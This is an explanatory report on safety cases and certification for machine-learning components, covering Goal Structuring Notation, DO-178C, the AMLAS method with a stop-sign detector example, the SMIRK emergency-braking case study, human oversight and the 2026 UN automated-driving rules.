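# Safety cases for machine-learning systems: why certification still depends on human judgement

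## What a safety case is, and what a learned component changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it. An assessor (a regulator, a certification body or an independent auditor) examines it and decides whether to accept it, or advises whoever decides. Certification is the formal last step, in which an authority declares that a product meets the rules and may enter service. British law has required safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways, and developers of self-driving vehicles now write them too. This report examines the difficulty that arises when part of the system is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Here that part is nearly always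 a deep neural network (DNN), which has many layers of simple numerical units whose weights are set by training.

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the barrier closes before the train arrives". Evidence is whatever the author offers to support a claim, such as test results, analyses, proofs, reviews or operating records. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as a barrier standing open as a train approaches. Residual risk is the risk left after all the safety measures have taken effect. The definition includes the word "acceptably" because this risk is never zero. Even for a boiler, people must judge how much risk is acceptable. In Britain, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National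 Coal Board employee.

### Where safety cases came from

In Britain, safety cases began in the nuclear industry. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and the duty to produce a safety case. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and let them choose the methods. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Safety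 cases reached the railways in 1994, after two serious accidents and during a privatisation that split the network among many companies.

The early cases were long prose documents. In the late 1970s British engineers were preparing a case for an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and they found no good way to fit the computers into a narrative. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the modern form to their solution, which was to add an explicit argument for why the evidence met the goals. ("Assurance case" is the wider term: the same structure, applied to security or reliability as well as safety.)

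It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the industry adopting them. But an industry changes in many ways after a disaster like Piper Alpha, and Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Airliners have an extremely low accident rate, and authorities certify them without requiring a safety case. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

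### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Most published safety cases for learned components use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines the symbols in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Here is an invented example for a driverless airport shuttle.

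| Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | rectangle | The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the service road |
| Context C1 | box with rounded ends | Service road only, daylight, no snow, at most 25 km/h |
| Strategy S1 | parallelogram | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Assumption A1 | oval marked "A" | The hazard list contains every credible hazard |
| Goal G2 | rectangle | The shuttle stops before it reaches a person on the road |
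| Goal G3 | rectangle | The doors stay shut while the shuttle moves |
| Solution Sn1 | circle | Track-test report |
| Solution Sn2 | circle | Fault tree for the door lock |

Goals are claims, and solutions point to evidence. A fault tree is a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause a hazard. Lines with solid arrowheads show support and run from G1 down to the strategy, S1, from S1 to G2 and G3, and from those to the two circles. Lines with hollow arrowheads connect the context to G1 and the assumption to S1. The diagram represents the argument that if G2 and G3 are true, and A1 holds, then G1 is true within the conditions of C1. Real safety cases cover far more than two hazards. Cases for petrochemical sites often run to several hundred pages.

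C1 describes the shuttle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work safely. The term comes from the car industry. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that European aviation uses it slightly differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and keeps "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the learned component alone. This report uses the car industry's meaning unless stated otherwise.

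Software can detect some faults in such a diagram, such as a goal with nothing under it or a loop, which the notation forbids so that no claim can support itself. It cannot determine from the diagram whether A1 is true. An assumption in GSN is by definition a statement that the author has deliberately left unsupported, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

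The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. The two differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the five kinds of step CAE allows: dividing a claim into parts, replacing it with a claim about an equivalent object, making it more precise, calculating or proving it, and attaching evidence directly.

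A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. Rushby compares it to a hazard, but one in the argument rather than the system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) distinguishes three kinds. A log in which the shuttle struck a test dummy would rebut G2 because it supports the opposite conclusion. Discovering that every track test used an adult in dry weather would undercut the step from the tests to G2, because the results could be accurate and still fail to show that the shuttle would stop for a child in the rain. Discovering that the test report describes last year's software would undermine the evidence itself.

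People often mistake more familiar documents for a safety case. A risk assessment lists hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. A safety case uses that assessment, but must also include an argument that the safety measures work and that the residual risk is acceptable. A compliance checklist records that the developer produced everything a standard requires, but leaves out why those items show that the system is safe. Sujan and colleagues found that some people in the car industry treated the safety case as a repository for the paperwork required by ISO 26262, their functional-safety standard. A benchmark score, such as 99% of pedestrians detected in a public set of images, is evidence and belongs in one of the circles at the bottom of the diagram. Somebody still has to argue that those images resemble the service road, that the missed 1% do not all fall in the same few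 seconds of driving, and that the brakes act in time.

### How authorities approve conventional software

Aviation has the most developed method for certifying software, and it is a useful baseline because most of its steps produce something an assessor can check. The governing document is DO-178C, published in 2011. Compliance with its predecessor had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015).

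Safety analysis of the aircraft produces requirements for each function that software will perform. Engineers refine these into high-level requirements for the software, then into an architecture and low-level requirements, and then into source code. A low-level requirement has to be detailed enough that a programmer can write the code from it alone.

Traces link the levels. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives a simple example, a comment above a function with the number of the requirement it implements. Engineers usually add traces by hand and can use them to find gaps. Code that traces to no requirement may be unnecessary or may do something nobody asked for. If a requirement has no code, someone probably forgot to implement it.

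DO-178C also calls for reviews and tests. For the most critical software, Level A, it lists 71 objectives, and people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. Reviewers check, for example, that the high-level requirements agree with the system requirements, don't contradict one another and can be verified. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there.

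All this establishes that the software meets its requirements. The aircraft-level analysis has to determine separately whether those requirements are safe. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. He added that nobody really knows why the method works so well, since DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its objectives.

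### How training works, and which links it breaks

Suppose claim G2, that the shuttle stops for people, depends on a deep neural network that finds people in camera images. No engineer can define in pixels what a person looks like, so the developers take a different approach.

The developers collect images, and annotators draw a box around every person. The developers divide the labelled images into three sets, for training, validation and testing. They choose an architecture, which specifies the number of layers of units and how these connect. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The developers also choose a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how wrong the network's output is on an image. The training software runs images through the network, computes the loss, shifts each weight a little in the direction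 that reduces the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. The developers look at the results on the validation set, alter the architecture or the settings, and train again until they reach their target. The result is a long list of numbers, the final weights. The developers use the test set only after this, to measure the network's final quality.

The high-level requirement to find people still applies, but Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements cannot exist for such functions. If engineers could break "find the people" down into steps precise enough to program, they would not need a DNN. They can trace the code that runs the network to requirements in the usual way, but that code would be the same if the network had been trained to find suitcases. The network's ability to find people comes from its weights, and engineers cannot trace any weight or group of weights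 to a particular requirement. Without low-level requirements, there can be no low-level tests. Coverage measures also lose most of their meaning, because the code is largely repeated multiplication and addition, and a single image will exercise nearly all of it.

According to a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". This means that nobody can work out from the requirement what a network will output for a given input. A network with fixed weights is still ordinarily deterministic, giving the same output for the same input like any other program.

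The data do part of the job of the missing requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl propose that the training set, the architecture and the training settings should together replace the low-level requirements, since these are what the training software needs to produce the network. But tracing them is awkward. For example, a requirement to recognise obstacles in urban surroundings applies equally to every urban photograph in the set, so tracing each photograph to it justifies none of them in particular. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest adding a document that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that individual images can be traced to those parts. Someone has to choose the parts, and whatever that person leaves out may also be missing from the data. A later section discusses the specification gap, which is the difference between what people want and what the data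 encode.

Failures are also harder to find in a learned component. A tester can read the conditions in written code, see where behaviour changes, and test on either side of the boundary, but cannot read the weights of a large vision network this way. The network may fail on an input that differs from its training images in a way nobody anticipated. More testing helps, but Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. Developers also use deep neural networks for tasks on which some errors are normal, so they cannot expect a perfect test score.

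The effects of a change are also harder to trace in a learned component. After correcting a function in conventional software, a programmer can use the traces to find which requirements and tests are affected. Retraining a network can change every weight. A developer who adds a thousand images of people in wheelchairs may improve detection of them but lose some accuracy on cyclists, and the network's structure doesn't narrow the search for such losses. Even the random seed and the version of the training software are part of what identifies a trained network, so after retraining, the old test results describe a different component from the one now in the shuttle.

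These breaks come from the kind of task more than from neural networks as such. No one has a table that specifies what a pedestrian looks like, but a new generation of aircraft collision-avoidance systems does work from tables, which give the right advice to the pilot for each combination of positions and speeds. Because these tables are too big for current aircraft computers, engineers have trained networks to reproduce simplified versions of them in less memory. Christensen and colleagues checked their networks against the table entry by entry. The better designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table supplied the right answer for the rest, so the combined system was correct for every entry.

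Conventional approval can cover some learned components. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fits them into the existing process up to Level C, including a network that classifies runway signs. At the more critical levels, they report, standard verification methods are insufficient. An applicant who departs from the usual methods of DO-178C must justify the alternative, and the 2011 edition names an assurance case as one way to present that justification.

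## How a safety case for a learned component is built

A developer who cannot trace a requirement to particular weights needs another way to argue that the network is safe enough. Researchers at the University of York have published a method for building such arguments, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method as a manual of activities, notes and short examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it and applies it to a single example throughout, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car on British roads.

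AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release and stay fixed afterwards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn from rewards. The method has six stages, which run alongside development. After a bad result in one stage, the team often has to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
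|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the system and environment descriptions | Machine-learning (ML) safety requirements, stated in terms that a test of the network can measure; results of validating them | The ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and the network satisfies them |
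| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the data came about; validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the network |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The trained network; a development log; internal test results | The development of the network is sufficient |
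| 5. Verification | The network; verification data; ML safety requirements | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The network meets each ML safety requirement on inputs absent from its development |
| 6. Deployment | The network; the system and environment descriptions; the specification of the target computer | A log of deployment assumptions; a report on the target computer; an integration test plan and its results | The component still satisfies its safety requirements in the finished system |

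Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks in curly brackets. The developer fills the blanks with the names of the actual component, documents and test results. The bottom claims of one pattern are the top claims of another, so the six completed diagrams join to form the component's safety case. Most of the patterns also include at least one justification box for explaining why, say, the chosen kind of verification is good enough, but the developer must come up with a good reason.

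### From tolerable misses to limits per frame

In the stop-sign example, a camera sends video to an object detector, a neural network that draws a bounding box around each object in a frame (a single image of the video) and labels the object. A database combines the results with those from other sensors and tracks objects over time. A decision component then controls the brakes, accelerator and steering.

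The analysts begin with the whole car. They decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and they estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance. To invent some figures, if they accept one miss in 10,000 miles and expect 50 signs per 1,000 miles, the car may miss one sign in 500. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so its limit per frame can be looser than that. How much looser depends on the frame rate and on how many detections the decision component needs before it brakes. The distance at which detection has to start depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking performance. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

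- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of detecting a stop sign where none exists is less than 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These limits are safe only in combination with the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a detector just inside SR2 could report a non-existent stop sign about once every ten seconds, so the decision component has to ignore isolated detections. Whether SR1 is safe also depends on how misses cluster. A car at 30 miles an hour takes about six seconds, or sixty frames, to cover 80 metres, and three scattered misses would do no harm. But if testers pool the frames of all signs, a detector that never recognises one sign in twenty, perhaps because ivy covers it, also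 reaches 95%. SR1 does not specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all of them together.

The top claim of the whole argument also depends on the explicit assumption that the car's safety analysis identified the right requirements for the detector. AMLAS leaves support for that assumption to the car's safety case.

### Turning the requirements into a metric

A network's test report contains no entry for "safe in 95% of frames within 80 metres", so in stage 2 the developers translate. Paterson and colleagues combine SR1, SR2 and SR3 into MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. MLR2 requires the same score across listed conditions:

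| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

A detector attaches a confidence score to every box, and the developers choose a threshold below which the car ignores the box. Precision is the share of the remaining detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Mean average precision is the average of this area over all classes of object, and MLR1 has only one class.

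A detector's average precision is the area under its precision-recall curve. This area cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold, because precision is at most 1 and counts as zero beyond that recall. For example, a detector might be tested on 1,000 frames with one stop sign in each. If it finds 900 of the signs, makes no false detections, and never finds the other 100 however low the threshold, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It meets MLR1 but misses 10% of the signs, twice what SR1 allows.

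Raising the limit in MLR1 to 0.95 would not fix this, because average precision summarises performance over all thresholds and the car will use only one. Suppose a second detector gives its 900 highest scores to real signs and its next 900 to false detections, then finds the last 100 signs with one more false detection for each. Its average precision is about 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a threshold strict enough to exclude the false detections, it misses 10% of the signs. To find 95% of them, the developers would have to accept about 950 false detections in 1,000 frames, when SR2 allows only 1%.

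The translation of SR3 has a similar flaw. Detectors usually score position by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a detection must reach an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, a box of the right size around a sign 75 centimetres wide fails once it is more than 25 centimetres off to the side, which is much stricter than the 1.2 metres SR3 allows. But a box centred on the sign with only half the right area also scores 0.5, and if the car judges distance by the size of the box, a sign 80 metres away will appear to be 113 metres away. Paterson and colleagues ask the developer to show that any overlap that violates MLR1 also violates SR3. A safety case needs the converse, that any position error that violates SR3 also violates MLR1.

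AMLAS requires a written justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and a second activity in which experts review the translation or developers test it in simulation. A reviewer who worked through the definition of average precision would find the error, but someone who read only the test report, with its score of 0.90 against a limit of 0.90, would not. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call the missing step a side claim in their safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory. Whenever an author replaces "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements", the side claim has to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. MLR1 is well-defined but not valid. Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to choose precise metrics for safety requirements among the method's open questions.

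Hawkins and colleagues attribute the difficulty to handing perception over from an accountable person to a network. A driver knows without being told which errors matter. They call the difference between these implicit intentions and the explicit requirements a "semantic gap", which is part of what this report calls the specification gap.

### Data, training and verification

In stage 3 the developers write data requirements under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance means that the images resemble what the car's camera will record. Accuracy concerns the labels, balance concerns the number of examples of each class, and completeness concerns the coverage of the conditions in MLR2. For the stop-sign detector, the images must represent those from the car's own camera (DR1), and all signs must be ones found on UK roads (DR2). Each box must enclose the entire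 stop sign, even where something hides part of it (DR3). Every sign in the Highway Code must appear equally often (DR4), and the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions (DR5). The list in MLR2 allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones.

The imagined data set meets none of these requirements without human intervention. The pictures were taken with a different camera, so the developers argue that its resolution is identical and its other characteristics comparable. The pictures come from Germany, and someone has to remove signs that British roads lack. Labellers need training on partly hidden objects, and someone has to check a random sample of their labels afterwards. Some wildlife warnings are too rare to balance, so the developers merge them into a single class. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because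 there are too few real ones. All of this may be reasonable, but merging the wildlife signs satisfies DR4 by changing what counts as a sign, and the synthetic rain helps only if the network responds to it as it would to real rain.

Labels can also be wrong in ways that change the results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists set the labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

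Training in stage 4 produces many candidate networks. The developers of the stop-sign detector choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has worked in similar settings. They start from weights that an earlier team trained for an autonomous truck, and they record each choice and its reason in the development log. Then they run the candidates on the internal test data. Several may meet every requirement, with some missing fewer signs and others producing fewer false detections. The test results don't determine which is safer, because that depends on how the car behaves after each kind of error.

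For stage 5, people outside the development team collect the verification data and keep them hidden from the developers. Developers who know the test images can adjust the network to handle those images without making it better at the general problem. The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. Experts on driving and on earlier systems help pick these cases.

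The example includes a separate test for fog. A tool called DeepCert adds increasing amounts of artificial fog until average precision falls below 0.90, which happens at a level of 0.5 in an illustrative plot. The robustness requirement holds if the car will never encounter fog that thick, but somebody has to decide how thick a real fog 0.5 corresponds to. Another stated aim was for the detector to do no worse in fog than a highly competent driver, but the plot includes no measurement of drivers.

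### Deployment

Stage 6 covers the differences between the network in the laboratory and the network in the car. The car's computer runs TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version of the training software that stores each weight with fewer digits. This can make the detector less accurate, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer and check the results against SR1, SR2 and SR3. They also record every assumption about the hardware, software libraries and likely inputs. The car needs monitors that detect when an assumption no longer holds, and a safe way to respond, such as switching to another component.

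Some problems appear only once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues report that users of an AMLAS-based system for diagnosing prostate cancer encountered hazards in clinical use that were not in the original analysis. In one case, the system correctly detected a cancer but marked too little of the tissue. As a result, the team returned to the hazard analysis that feeds stage 1. A later section covers how to update a safety case after release.

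### Where the method relies on people

The two versions of AMLAS together call for human choice or review at the points below. The last column shows the basis they give for each decision.

| Stage | What people decide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many failures are tolerable | Comparison with an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users |
| 1 | Whether the description of the environment is complete | Discussion between safety engineers and ML developers |
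| 2 | Which metric and threshold to use | A trade-off between kinds of error, with a written justification |
| 2 | Which conditions vary, and how widely | Domain experts |
| 2 | Whether the ML safety requirements preserve the original intent | Expert review or simulation |
| 3 | Whether the data requirements are sufficient | Expert review and statistical analysis |
| 3 | What the correct label is | Training of labellers, agreement between several of them, spot checks by experts |
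| 3 | Whether a gap between the data and the requirements matters | A written justification |
| 4 | What type of network to train | Expert knowledge and previous practice |
| 4 | Which candidate to keep | A trade-off between conflicting requirements |
| 5 | Which hard cases to test, and whether they are enough | Domain experts, with a written justification |
| 5 | How independent the verification team must be | How critical the network is |
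| 6 | Whether a change of hardware or software matters | Tests on the target device, and a justification that the tests suffice |
| 6 | How the system should respond when an assumption fails | Safety analysis of the whole system |

Measurements inform many of these decisions. Even a simulation, though, requires someone to choose the scenarios and to judge whether the simulator is realistic.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

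Unlike the stop-sign detector, which is an illustration, SMIRK is a working program that provides emergency braking for a simulated car. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and data with a safety case for the component that recognises pedestrians. The team came from a Swedish research institute and several engineering companies, and believed this was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK alongside assurance work on other driving components, including the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo software.

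SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a YOLO network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training images, and a set of rules excludes implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full force.

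The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this small domain, the case needs all 34 documents, data sets and other items that the 2021 version of AMLAS prescribes. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for the lack of tools to manage such evidence or generate the case from it.

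A workshop of engineers from all the partner organisations identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", where the car makes an emergency stop for no reason. This can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The requirements therefore limit both kinds of error at one fixed confidence threshold. Testers can compare each limit directly with a count of errors, which avoids the problem with MLR1.

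The limits have a weaker basis. The main one, that the network must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they do not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. Human review improved other requirements. In a formal inspection of the specification, automotive engineers noticed that it lacked requirements to recognise pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance, and the project added both.

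The simulator offers eight human figures. The team trained the network on three of them, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. One company led the development and engineers from another carried out the verification. The network scored as follows on the verification data, alone and with its check for unfamiliar objects.

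| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

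The network fails the third requirement without the check. The check is an out-of-distribution detector, designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct pedestrians, it should do worse on a cone or a pyramid, so SMIRK rejects any object whose average squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The developers turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders.

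The check rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training data dressed like him. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly. The project's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the check's unreliability at close range, but not the construction worker. In the four main driving scenarios that included him, the car still braked.

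The paper gives two different limits for the last row of the table. The specification requires that no pedestrian be missed in more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may fail, but the test results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% with the check is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% that the specification allows. SMIRK nonetheless passed verification on all its requirements.

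The team then tested the complete system in simulated driving. From 2,430 possible combinations, they chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians so that every pair of values appeared at least once. They also ran 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, and repeated all the tests with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian at the first possible moment and never for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full 16 metres per second. Both scenarios count as passes because the criterion only required SMIRK to start braking.

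Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to one. They expect the data and deployment stages to change the most. The simulator contains only what a script places in it, so the network has been exposed to almost none of the clutter of a real roadside. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes another, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. The case also does not cover deliberate attacks or interaction with other driver-assistance systems. Although SMIRK is a demonstrator confined to a simulator, the industrial partners were reluctant to be associated with anything that might imply liability, and the project removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what.

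## The two human roles, and what certification rules ask of each

People help keep SMIRK safe in two ways. Automotive engineers inspected the specification during development and noticed missing requirements. The driver can still brake if the network misses a pedestrian. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both roles, although they protect against different failures.

The engineers exercised judgement in assessment by deciding whether the claims, reasoning and evidence in a safety case were good enough. Developers do this when they review their own work, and the assessor does it before approval. The driver provides oversight in operation by supervising, confirming or overriding the system's decisions. An assessor can spend months on documents about every situation the system might meet, and can keep the whole product out of service. A driver may have two seconds to respond to one situation,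 and can correct only what the system is doing at that moment.

### A truck, a cockpit assistant and a scan reader

A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to check its steering, but staff in a remote centre may still play a part. A British paper for the United Nations group that drafts rules on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, sorts their work into four categories. Remote termination disables the driving system until someone reverses the order. In remote fleet management, staff observe the vehicles without driving them. In remote assistance, they supply information while the truck continues to drive itself, and in remote driving, they take over the driving. An assistant who tells the truck that it may pass a broken-down van oversees that one decision, but not the truck's reaction to a cyclist a moment later. The safety of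 nearly everything else the truck does depends on what developers and assessors decided before it left the depot.

Suppose a learned component in an airliner recommends where to divert when a passenger falls ill. The pilots provide oversight in operation, because they can reject the recommendation. Engineers at the aviation authority judge the safety case beforehand. If the case includes the claim that pilots will notice a bad recommendation, the engineers must judge that claim too. Evidence for it might come from simulator sessions in which instructors give the crew bad recommendations.

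A scan-reading network marks suspected tumours, and a doctor confirms or rejects each mark. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch tumours the network left unmarked, unless the doctor also reads the rest of the scan. The prostate system described earlier found a cancer but marked too little of the tissue, and a doctor who checked only whether there was cancer under the mark would have confirmed it. Each confirmation also concerns only one patient. Even if a hospital's doctors confirm thousands of findings, nobody is deciding whether the network is fit for use unless someone collects the results and has the power to withdraw the network.

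### Oversight as a substitute for evidence

A developer who cannot show that a network is reliable enough can sometimes add a person to catch its errors. Let *p* be the probability that the network makes a dangerous error on a given case, and *q* the probability that the person misses the error when it occurs. The rate of uncaught errors is *p* × *q*. If the hazard analysis allows one uncaught error in 10,000 cases, and the tests show only that the network makes no more than one error in 100, the person must miss no more than one in 100 of those errors. The developer then needs evidence that the person is that reliable.

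*q* must be estimated from the cases that the network gets wrong. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a network misses 10% of tumours and a doctor reading alone also misses 10%. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss 1%. But faint tumours are hard for everyone to see, and if the doctor overlooks half of the tumours that the network overlooks, the pair misses 5%. If the doctor looks only at the areas the network marks, *q* is 1 for unmarked tumours and the pair misses 10%. The description "a doctor reviews the output" covers all three cases.

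A supervisor may also be able to catch only one kind of error. SMIRK's driver can brake after a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract an emergency stop that has already begun, so the limit on false alarms must be supported by evidence about the system alone. The UN's regulation on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver because these systems do not take over the whole driving task. That responsibility does not affect *q*, since a driver can be responsible for a crash without having had time to prevent it.

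The most obvious limit on a driver's ability to take over is time. In conditional automation, the driver may look away but must resume control when the system issues a request. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres a second, so if its driver has been watching a film and needs ten seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, the car travels about 300 metres first. The system must therefore handle any obstacle that its sensors detect at 150 metres. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the new UN rules on handovers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If there were too little time for a handover, the system would have to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. During a handover, it would give up control gradually, strengthen its warnings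 if the driver failed to respond, and take control back if the vehicle became unsafe.

Under these amendments, software would monitor the driver who supervises the system, so it would need a measurable test of whether the driver is "suitably engaged". The proposal no longer counts contact with the steering wheel as a sign of engagement. The driver would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the areas that matter for driving and respond appropriately to the handover. A camera can measure where the driver is looking, but this is only indirect evidence that the driver has understood the traffic. The driver's response is better evidence, but it comes only after the handover has begun.

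Over-trust is harder to prevent by design, because it grows as the network improves. People who have seen a system give the right answer hundreds of times tend to stop checking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that engineers cut the network's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and that the supervisor, now rarely needed, goes from missing one error in 100 to missing one in five. The rate of uncaught errors rises from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. A safety case that multiplied the network's new error rate by the supervisor's old miss rate would put it at one in 100,000.

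### Road vehicles: the UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists their main requirements: audited safety management, credible test environments, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after release. The rules consist of two texts with the same technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185, which covers trucks and buses as well as cars, is for countries such as Japan and the EU members, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation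 and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers before the vote, explains that each country decides separately whether and how to adopt this template.

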